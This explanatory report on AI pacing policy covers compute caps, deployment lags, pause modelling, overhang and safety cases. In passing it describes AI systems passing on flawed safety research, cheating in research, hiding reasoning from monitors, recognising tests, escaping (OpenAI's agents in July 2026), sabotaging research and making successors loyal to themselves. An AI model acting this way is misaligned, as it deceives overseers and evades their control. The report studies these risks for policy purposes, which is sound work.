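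Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems doing alignment research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if they have no hidden agenda. They note that capability researchers can usually measure what they want by training a model and scoring it. Alignment researchers want to know what a system would do if it had the chance to cause serious harm, and they can't safely give it that chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it predicts the real danger. People often get such judgments wrong, and they may not find out until it is too late.

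Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this worse. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Thousands of agents running on the same model may share the same blind spots. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time, but if they share one blind spot, the figure is 20 percent. Someone who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will underestimate the chance that all three tests miss the system by a factor of 25, even if every test report is accurate.

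Safety research that looks good but isn't could be worse than research that is merely unproductive. When research is visibly going badly, a regulator has a reason to extend a delay, but if the regulator is misled by apparent progress, it may end the delay with much less safety knowledge than it thinks it has.

Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Alignment research also gets some feedback from real failures that do little damage, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. How much this feedback helps depends on whether far more capable systems fail in similar ways.

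Agents might eventually check each other's work, but they aren't ready to do it alone. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a test of whether research agents can find where cheating happened in a piece of research, and current agents don't do this well enough.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Even correct safety research can also stop being useful. Many developers check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts. This works less well if the model can solve hard problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

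This is one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, for which Lindsey was writing, has changed its priorities. The team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why models have misbehaved. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where researchers could measure progress.

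Both changes are understandable, and the new work may well reduce danger sooner. But a company that could count on ten more years might get more from the long-term research, whereas one that expects a decisive system in 18 months probably wouldn't. If the ten years were granted one at a time, researchers could keep choosing short-term projects. The value of a slowdown therefore depends partly on whether researchers know in advance how long it will last.

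Gan works out how fading knowledge and better specimens affect the timing of a pause. In the calculation below, the pause lasts 12 months, the company moves its capability researchers' chips to safety work, and the probability of catastrophe without a pause is always 75 percent. Productivity and usefulness are measured from the start of the 18-month takeoff period to its end.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk removed by starting at once | Risk removed by starting in the best month |
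|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Having better AI systems to study doesn't justify waiting here on its own, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also becomes less useful over time, and even then it reduces risk by just three more points. Amodei's view of 2023 fits that case, since lessons from simple chatbots might not have helped much with today's agents. But his comparison with bacteria implies far more than a threefold difference in research productivity, and a large enough difference would justify waiting much longer.

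### What a regulator could promise

Gan asks whether a regulator who doesn't yet know how productive safety research is could promise both to keep the danger in any month below a set limit and to delay no new capability by more than 12 months relative to full-speed development. The regulator might choose 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

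The ceiling in the example is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final system would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.

Suppose a company gives all its chips to safety research, 20 times the usual share. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated chips and that the other half grows with the square root of the number of chips. Learning is then 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.74, times as fast as usual, so each halving takes 2.9 months and the company needs at least 17.2 months to complete them all.

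The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay gives the company 30 months. If research is only a fraction *a* as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum time becomes 17.2/*a* months, which is more than 30 whenever *a* is below 0.57. In that case, no rule can fulfill both promises.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because a company that gave every chip to safety for 30 months could never build the final system. Gan therefore looks for a workable plan and calls it "learn-then-replay". The company stops improving its AI for 12 months and puts all its chips into safety research. It then develops its AI just as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

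The plan works because the company's computing power keeps growing during the wait. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. Following the old path then takes 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, leaving 87.5 percent for safety.

Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that keeps both promises nor ruled one out.

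Under learn-then-replay, customers get nothing for 30 months, which a private company probably couldn't survive without enormous public support. If the company returned to its usual spending on safety after the first year, customers would get most of the spare chips, but research would have to be 1.08 times as productive as Gan assumes. The plan also depends on early lessons remaining useful. If half of that knowledge is lost as AI becomes more capable, research would again have to be more productive than Gan assumes.

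These thresholds depend on how dangerous the final system is. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75 and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum would be about 10.5 months, and both promises would be impossible only below 0.35. A regulator who thinks AI is less dangerous can therefore rely on weaker research.

### What a measurement would need

Gan concludes that a regulator needs to know how much safety research reduces the hazard and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models. An experiment could try to measure both at once.

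Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in 8 of every 10,000 realistic tasks. A team works on the problem for six months, and the rate on tasks the team has never seen falls to 4 in 10,000. The research has halved the rate, a reduction of about 11 percent a month. The team then uses the same methods, unchanged, on the next, stronger model. If they also cut that model's rate from 8 to 4, the knowledge has carried over completely. If they cut it only to 5.7, then by Gan's measure, half of the knowledge has been lost. To find the stronger model's rate without the new methods, the company would also have to train a version without them.

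Chen and colleagues' study has several of these features, including hidden tests and larger models, but its scores don't measure how much the danger of catastrophe falls. In one run, the agents tried to reduce sycophancy and closed about 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. If the danger of catastrophe had fallen by 29 percent, that would equal four months of research at Gan's rate, and the run took at most two days. But sycophancy is common and easy to test for, while the failures that could cause a catastrophe may be rare, or may not exist yet in any model researchers can study.

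Showing that a failure is rare also takes many tests. To be 95 percent confident that something happens less than once in a million tasks, researchers need about three million tasks in a row without seeing it. The model must also behave in tests as it would outside the laboratory, and it may not if it detects that it is being tested.

Finally, a regulator who wants to make a guarantee has to rule out the low values, so an average isn't enough. In Gan's scenario, 0.57 and 0.69 correspond to research that removes 4.8 and 5.8 percent of later danger a month at the usual level of spending. A study would have to distinguish 4.8 from 5.8 percent to settle whether the regulator can safely promise learn-then-replay, and no experiment on automated alignment research has come anywhere near that precision.

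## Whether progress catches up after a pause

A year-long pause delays later AI systems by less than a year if progress is faster afterwards. Critics of pausing call this the overhang problem. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or ideas that lets capability jump when a restriction ends. They worry that a pause adds time early, when AI systems are fairly safe, and takes some away later, when people need it most.

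### How an overhang builds up

Suppose a government stops companies from training stronger models for a year. Chip factories keep running, and companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. Researchers keep thinking of better ways to train models and testing some of them on a small scale. When the ban ends, the companies can move the extra chips into training and use all the new methods at once. Their next model may then improve on the last one by much more than any single model would have without the pause.

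The extra chips form a computing-power overhang, and the unused methods form an algorithmic overhang. Algorithmic overhang is harder to regulate because anyone with enough chips can try a method once researchers have published it.

A related claim is that a jump leaves society less time to adapt. If progress is steady, people live with each level of AI and can find its problems before the next level arrives. After a pause, they might meet several levels in quick succession. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period and then restarts at full speed crosses the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. People get an extra year to prepare, but during that year they have only the weakest system of the period.

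### How fast the chips would accumulate

The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures that Gan cites. Gan assumes that a company's total computing power keeps growing at that rate, quadrupling each year, and that its research speed rises with the square root of the computing power it uses. After a year's pause, the company would therefore restart at twice its old speed and finish the takeoff period only 5.2 months late. If computing power grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same equations would give a delay of 6.7 months.

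Chip production might also slow during a pause, depending on the rules. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, companies use all their chips to serve customers, so they still have a good reason to buy more. But in an international pause that nobody had prepared for, the group thinks each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. Few companies would buy chips they had to leave idle, unless they expected the pause to be short. Gan assumes computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, which probably exaggerates the overhang from a long or strict pause.

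### Whether new ideas need large experiments

If researchers need enormous computers to improve their algorithms, a pause on large training runs also limits the algorithmic overhang. Recent studies seem to disagree about whether they do.

According to one widely used estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual innovations from small language models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Even after adding estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

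Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help large models far more than small ones. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the older design to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs suggests that the switch to transformers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that switch and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They conclude that limits on computing power may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their largest transformer had only about 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and it leaves out everything invented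 after 2023.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He looked up how much computing power researchers had used to develop 36 innovations found in two leading open models. A cap of eight H100s, a standard AI chip, would still have allowed about half of them. His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps at large scale. The computing power used to develop a typical innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the same cap would block more innovations in future.

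The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues weigh them by their effect. The transformer fits both findings. Its inventors used a single machine with about a hundredth of the capacity of eight H100s, but the design saves far more compute at today's scale than it did at theirs.

During a pause, researchers limited to small experiments could still invent methods that help mainly at large scale, then get the full benefit when large training runs resume. But they would have trouble knowing which methods to trust because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method that works very well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Companies would probably end the pause with many candidate methods and need some time to sort through them.

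A long pause might also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have found methods suited to large scales because companies kept scaling up. If computing power stayed limited for years, they might learn to make much better use of small training runs. Capability would then keep rising during the pause, making the later jump smaller but the pause less effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a training run of fixed size would achieve after two years what now takes a run nine times as large, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit on training runs.

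AI systems that do research could speed all of this up if they don't need many more chips, but nobody knows whether they will. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from AI companies. In the first, research labour substitutes well for computing power. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips.

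Chips have so far contributed more than algorithms to progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the leading models' progress to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that developers share. If that pattern holds, most of the jump after a pause would come from chips.

### What catching up does to risk

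Catching up quickly isn't always bad. Gan works through a case where safety research achieves nothing and a company pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period while its computing power keeps growing. The company then goes back to spending half of its computing power on capability research.

Waiting 12 months at the first system's state hazard of 0.00235 a month adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. After the restart, the company passes through every later capability level faster than it would have without the pause, so the world spends less time with the more dangerous systems. This reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.201. Overall, the pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent.

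If computing power had stood still, the same pause would have added 0.0282 to the risk and removed none. The pause is worthwhile only because of the overhang. The amount of risk it removes hardly changes with its start date, but waiting becomes more dangerous as the current system becomes more capable. The two effects cancel out for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk, by 7.7 percentage points if it begins at month 15.

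This benefit is much smaller than the fall from 75 to 40 percent in Gan's main example, where computing power stands still. But most of the difference comes from safety research, which works in the main example and does nothing here. The table therefore changes one assumption at a time, using Gan's equations for a 12-month pause at the start. "Works" means that safety research continues at the usual rate in Gan's scenario.

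| | Safety research works | Safety research does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| Pause, computing power stands still | 40% | 76% |
| Pause, computing power grows, restart at the usual research share | 52% | 70% |
| Pause, computing power grows, restart at the old pace | 40% | 76% |

When safety research works, the overhang cuts the pause's gain over no pause from 35 points to 23. After the restart, the company reaches the end of the takeoff period in 11.2 months instead of 18, so safety researchers have nearly seven fewer months to learn from the systems along the way.

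These figures assume that step hazard is proportional to speed, which Gan names as a limitation. If doubling the speed doubled the total step hazard instead, the useless pause would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 78 percent, and the useful one would lower it to 59 percent rather than 52. An overhang could therefore make the useless pause slightly harmful instead of slightly helpful, but in this scenario it doesn't come close to cancelling the benefit of the useful pause.

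### Restarting at the old pace

The simplest reply to the overhang objection, given in the last row of the table, is that nobody has to use all the chips. A company whose computing power has grown can follow its old development path with a smaller share of its chips, as in Gan's learn-then-replay plan. It then reaches every capability level exactly a year late, without a jump.

Gan finds a similar gap when the company pauses and moves its capability researchers' chips to safety work. The probability of catastrophe is 15 percent if the company then returns to its old pace, and 20 percent if it pauses six weeks later and restarts with its usual research share.

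Somebody has to enforce the slower pace. Limiting research to a fixed share of the available chips isn't enough, because research would keep speeding up as the stock of chips grows, so the permitted share has to shrink over time. A government that can enforce a complete pause could probably enforce this limit too, if it still wanted to.

A pause might not last as long as planned. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and a government that ended a pause for that reason would want its companies to use every chip they had. The overhang objection is therefore much stronger against a pause that might end early than against one that ends on schedule.

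### Limiting the chips, or being able to destroy them

The collapse of a pause would be most dangerous after a long international agreement, because chips would have had years to accumulate. The AI Futures Project warns that this unused computing power, which it calls "dry tinder", could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves. It is less concerned about a pause in the United States alone, which it expects to last about a year at most.

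The group's own Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would create a great deal of dry tinder, because software progress would stop in about 2030 while the number of chips kept growing. Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, works out what would happen if it failed in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Computing power would be about 100 times higher by 2033, and another 100 times higher by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then last about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller speed-up, but takeoff would still last only about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

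There would also be an algorithmic overhang. Companies would publish their new methods, and an international body would ban the dangerous ones. A country that broke the agreement could immediately start using all the banned methods.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. As Forethought points out, if an ordinary takeoff is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast can hardly make things worse. But if a chip shortage would have prevented a fast takeoff, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, building up a huge stock of chips could create the danger that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

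Plan A tries to solve the problem by making the chips easy to find and destroy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, know where all the existing ones were, and put them in data centres that both could audit. The United States would build almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If one side cheated, the other could destroy its computing power. The plan's designers hope this would happen quickly enough to stop a takeoff that might last only days.

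Forethought mainly doubts that any country would respond to cheating by destroying the cheater's data centres. If China did this to the United States, it would lose its own data centres in return. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from striking, but Plan A requires a country to strike despite that fear. That country would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

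Governments could instead stop chips from accumulating by banning new data centres and chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better software. Forethought leans towards starting this way, partly because it is easier to reverse. Building more chips later would be easier than persuading people to destroy extremely valuable ones they already own.

A freeze on chips creates safety risks of its own. Companies with plenty of computing power can get more capability from large models that reason in readable text, but a shortage may lead them to use smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read. New software is also much easier to steal or copy than a data centre, and if researchers responded to the freeze by finding methods that work well on few chips, those methods would be the most useful to a secret project.

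## Rules for slowing down and the delay each produces

The delay a rule produces depends on what it restricts. A company that has to postpone a training run can keep developing better methods while it waits, but one that loses most of its research chips can't do much training or research. Researchers at the AI Futures Project have modelled several rules and estimate delays from a few days to about a year. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the estimate for a cap on research chips, and the others come from Lifland.

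| Rule | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| At most 15 percent of chips for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year, for the phase when AI improves fastest |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model may do AI research, from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-level AI |
| A wait of 14 days, throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for top-expert-level AI |
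| A six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days |

The group's forecasting model simulates how chips and research labour produce better AI, which then does more of the research itself. The researchers compare what happens with and without a rule, using their best guesses for inputs nobody knows. Lifland describes the delays from a 60-to-90-day wait as medians of wide distributions, so half of the simulated delays are shorter. He also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. The ranking of the rules by delay is probably more reliable than the exact figures, because many mistakes about the speed of AI progress would shift all the estimates in the same direction.

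### Stopping capability work

The simplest rule is a pause in which every chip must serve outside customers. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose it now with almost no preparation. Auditors with access to the company would check that it complied.

A company could stockpile training data before the pause began. It could also let another firm use its model to produce data, then buy that data back. To prevent this, the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Even then, engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

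The delay equals the length of the pause minus any time the company makes up afterwards. The pause also leaves no chips for safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capability research, which is much harder than identifying a customer.

Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

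### Capping the share of research chips

Larsen and Dean would let companies keep training models but limit the share of chips they use for capability research. In their hypothetical example, a company starts with 64 percent of its chips on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. Under the rule, the share for capability research falls to 19 percent and the share for serving customers rises to 51 percent.

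The company would log every job it runs, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. People and AI systems would sort the jobs, counting any that improve capabilities as capability research, even if they also help safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe several ways to cheat, such as using outside computing power or labelling capability research as something else. They think their basic system couldn't withstand such cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's chips, a company that reported using 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

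A fixed percentage also restricts a company less and less as it buys more chips. Cutting research from 64 to 15 percent of its chips leaves the company with about a quarter as many for research. If its computing power quadruples each year, as in Gan's scenario, it always has as many research chips as it would have had 12.6 months earlier without the cap. Under Gan's equations, the cap can therefore delay any milestone by at most 12.6 months, however long the cap lasts. This fits Larsen and Dean's estimate of about a year, although they used a different model. If the company was really using 21 percent under the cap, the limit would be 9.6 months.

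Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a version without this weakness. One of his options would limit capability research to a fixed amount of computing, equal to 10 percent of the company's computing budget at the end of 2026, however many chips the company buys later.

Larsen and Dean say a year's delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something that lasts longer, such as an international agreement.

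Regulators could take chips for safety research from customers instead of from capability research, which wouldn't delay AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources under a limit on how much customers can lose. If the company takes the chips from customers and does most of the extra safety research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, it falls to 14 percent. A government that let customers lose more might get better results from slowing capability research, but some of the benefit people expect from a slowdown may come from the extra safety research alone.

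### Making new models wait before they do research

A waiting period, also called a deployment lag, stops a company from using its newest model to develop the next one. The company can still sell the model and continue capability research with older ones. Amodei proposes starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency make the wait much longer. Westover suggests six months, and the AI Futures Project's best guess in August was nine.

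The wait slows research more when AI is improving faster, because a model of the same age is further behind the newest one. In Gan's scenario, a model at the end of the takeoff period makes research ten times as fast as one at the start. Two months into a full-speed takeoff, researchers using a two-month-old model would work only about 6 percent slower than with the newest one. At the end of the takeoff, they would work about 60 percent slower. This explains why Lifland's estimated delay is longer for top-expert-level AI than for full automation of AI research.

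Supporters see this as an advantage because the rule interferes most if AI progress explodes, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object. The public would also get each model before the company could use it for research, which would give outsiders some time to see what it can do. The rule would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

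Fourteen days is a very short wait, though. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that such waits over six generations of models would give people at most 84 extra days before AI escaped human control. This optimistically assumes that nobody makes progress during the waits. Lifland's estimate is lower, at about four weeks.

Enforcing a wait is also difficult. The main worry in Lifland (2026), *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, is that a company could run the new model on chips the auditors don't know about. It could also get research done through the version it sells to customers, or use a competitor's latest model. Auditors therefore need much the same record of every chip as they would to enforce a cap.

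In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) judge caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would prefer both, with the cap slowing companies immediately and the waiting period having more effect later.

Whether limits on research chips work better than waiting periods depends partly on why AI research has sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half once the calculation includes the extra chips a company would buy to keep its faster researchers busy. Tadepalli takes this as a reason to prefer limits on research chips. If METR's figure is closer to the truth, waiting periods look better.

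### Postponing one training run

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

In Lifland's model, dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The delay is short because the company continues its other research and builds up unused methods, an algorithmic overhang, for the January run. Lifland warns that these methods could also leak or reach Chinese companies.

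Six weeks is a very small slowdown. It could still improve safety if Anthropic makes the model harder to steal or better aligned before finishing it, but Lifland's figure doesn't measure that.

### Limiting the risk itself

All these rules restrict what companies do with chips and models, in the hope of reducing the danger. The AI Futures Project has also proposed limiting the danger directly. Several independent assessors would get the same access as employees, estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and average their estimates. If the limit were 1 percent a month, a company would have to slow down or add safeguards whenever the assessors' average for it was higher.

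The group admits that this limit is "enormously high". US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly limit also does little to control the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30. A company that slowed down and stayed just under the limit could therefore be more dangerous overall than one that finished sooner at the same monthly risk. Most companies would probably be well below the limit for much of the time. Gan points out that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly.

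The delay from a risk limit depends on how well safety research goes, so it can't be known in advance. Gan sets a limit that would delay AI by 12 months if safety research were as productive as the main scenario assumes. The same limit would cause a delay of 25 months if the research were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Under a cap on research chips, poor progress in safety research would change the risk but not the delay.

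Gan also compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to fit each set. The table gives the worst and best change in the probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of chips for customers and safety research | 15-point fall | 71-point fall |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | 21-point fall | 68-point fall |
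| Monthly risk limit | 24-point rise | 74-point fall |
| Waiting period before new models do research | 12-point rise | 36-point fall |

The risk limit and the waiting period can raise the danger because most of the delay they cause comes late, when companies already have very dangerous systems. But the AI Futures Project argued in August that delay is most valuable late, because better AI systems can do more safety research. Gan's results support this view if safety research gets more productive as AI improves or as companies add chips, or if serious danger continues after the takeoff period. Otherwise, rules that get more safety research done early look much more reliable.

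### The dispute over safety cases

A related approach would make a company prove that each model is safe. The company would write a safety case, a structured argument that outsiders can review, and would have to stop if independent auditors found it unconvincing. Amodei wants governments to block companies from training or using models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. According to elifland and romeo, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also prefers blocking dangerous models to moving chips, and would focus on how companies use their models internally.

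The best argument for a safety-case rule is that it can target a specific danger more precisely than a general slowdown can. Suppose auditors catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. A cap on research chips would leave the model in use, whereas a safety-case rule could force the company to withdraw it until someone had fixed the problem. The AI Futures Project adds that the rule would give companies a reason to choose safer designs, such as models that reason in text people can read, even if those designs cost more to run.

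Westover, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks this is the wrong way to slow down now. His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgments while companies pressed them to approve the next model. He expects dangerous development to continue "with a stamp of approval".

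He also thinks the rule would work too late. A company that gets close to building a dangerous model has already developed methods that someone could steal, even if it never uses the model. Other companies and countries also have little reason to trust a promise to stop later, but they can see the sacrifice a company makes by slowing down now.

Westover has good reason to doubt the audits, because it is hard to test for rare failures in models that may recognise when they are being tested. But his argument is stronger against relying on safety cases alone than against using them at all. Lifland shares many of his concerns but still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own risks. A cap on research chips could slow every company now, and regulators could block a model when auditors find a specific problem. If a safety case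 turned out to be wrong, the cap would still give people more time to notice.

Others would slow down only if certain dangers appear. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants experts to decide which kinds of automated AI research would be too risky and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making automated research safer. IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

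This approach appeals to people who doubt that automated research will speed AI up very much. IFP notes that independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests did. But governments might still be arguing about the thresholds when companies reach them. IFP's 23 immediate recommendations are therefore mostly preparation, such as collecting better information about AI research and giving the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year.

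### What companies and governments have agreed to

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a federal law. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. The other two principles are the waiting period and the rule that blocks models whose safety hasn't kept up. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on both points, Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

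Anthropic has started doing some of this voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for capability research, though safety and security teams still can. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could drop them. As Häggström complains, Anthropic won't adopt the more effective 60-to-90-day wait by itself, so that measure depends on competitors or Congress.

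OpenAI is the most important competitor here. Altman has backed pacing since September, and Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new way to measure capability. That measure could help regulators decide when a model has crossed a threshold, but it won't slow anyone down until somebody attaches a limit to it.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says it also supports steps similar to his plan for independent evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence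 with tech czars*).

The accord gives regulators nothing to enforce, and it doesn't seem to be an attempt to slow AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the same day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

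California may act first, through SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. It would cap research chips and impose a waiting period, starting on 1 April 2027, but doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and think it might, quite optimistically, delay AI by about a year. They have advised one of the bill's sponsors.

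Their biggest concern is an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 calculations. Better methods may already let a company train a small new model that does research better than the older, larger ones the waiting period would allow. The bill may also pass too late, because the authors' median estimates for full automation of AI research all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. Even if it passes in time, independent checks on how companies use their chips wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

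## The case for faster progress in the United States

None of the American rules described so far would bind a company in China, so some people conclude that the United States should speed up instead. They argue that if a dangerous technology is coming anyway, the safest thing a careful country can do is build it first, by a wide margin.

### The argument

Somebody is going to build AI that outperforms human experts at nearly everything, because the rewards are enormous and no government can stop every company in every country. An American slowdown would therefore do little to prevent such AI, but it could change who builds it first.

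A careless developer is more likely to lose control of its systems, and a developer that keeps control could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that authoritarians could use superintelligence "for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally". A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might itself count as a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so even people who care only about existential risk have reason to worry about it.

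Proponents also argue that American developers are more careful than their rivals, or at least more accountable, because they face independent courts, a free press and elected legislators. A large lead would give them time to work on safety. A country two years ahead when AI becomes really dangerous could stop for a year and still finish first, but with a lead of only two months, it could hardly stop at all. Aschenbrenner thought the greatest risks would come from a tight race, in which each side would be afraid to be cautious in case the other got ahead.

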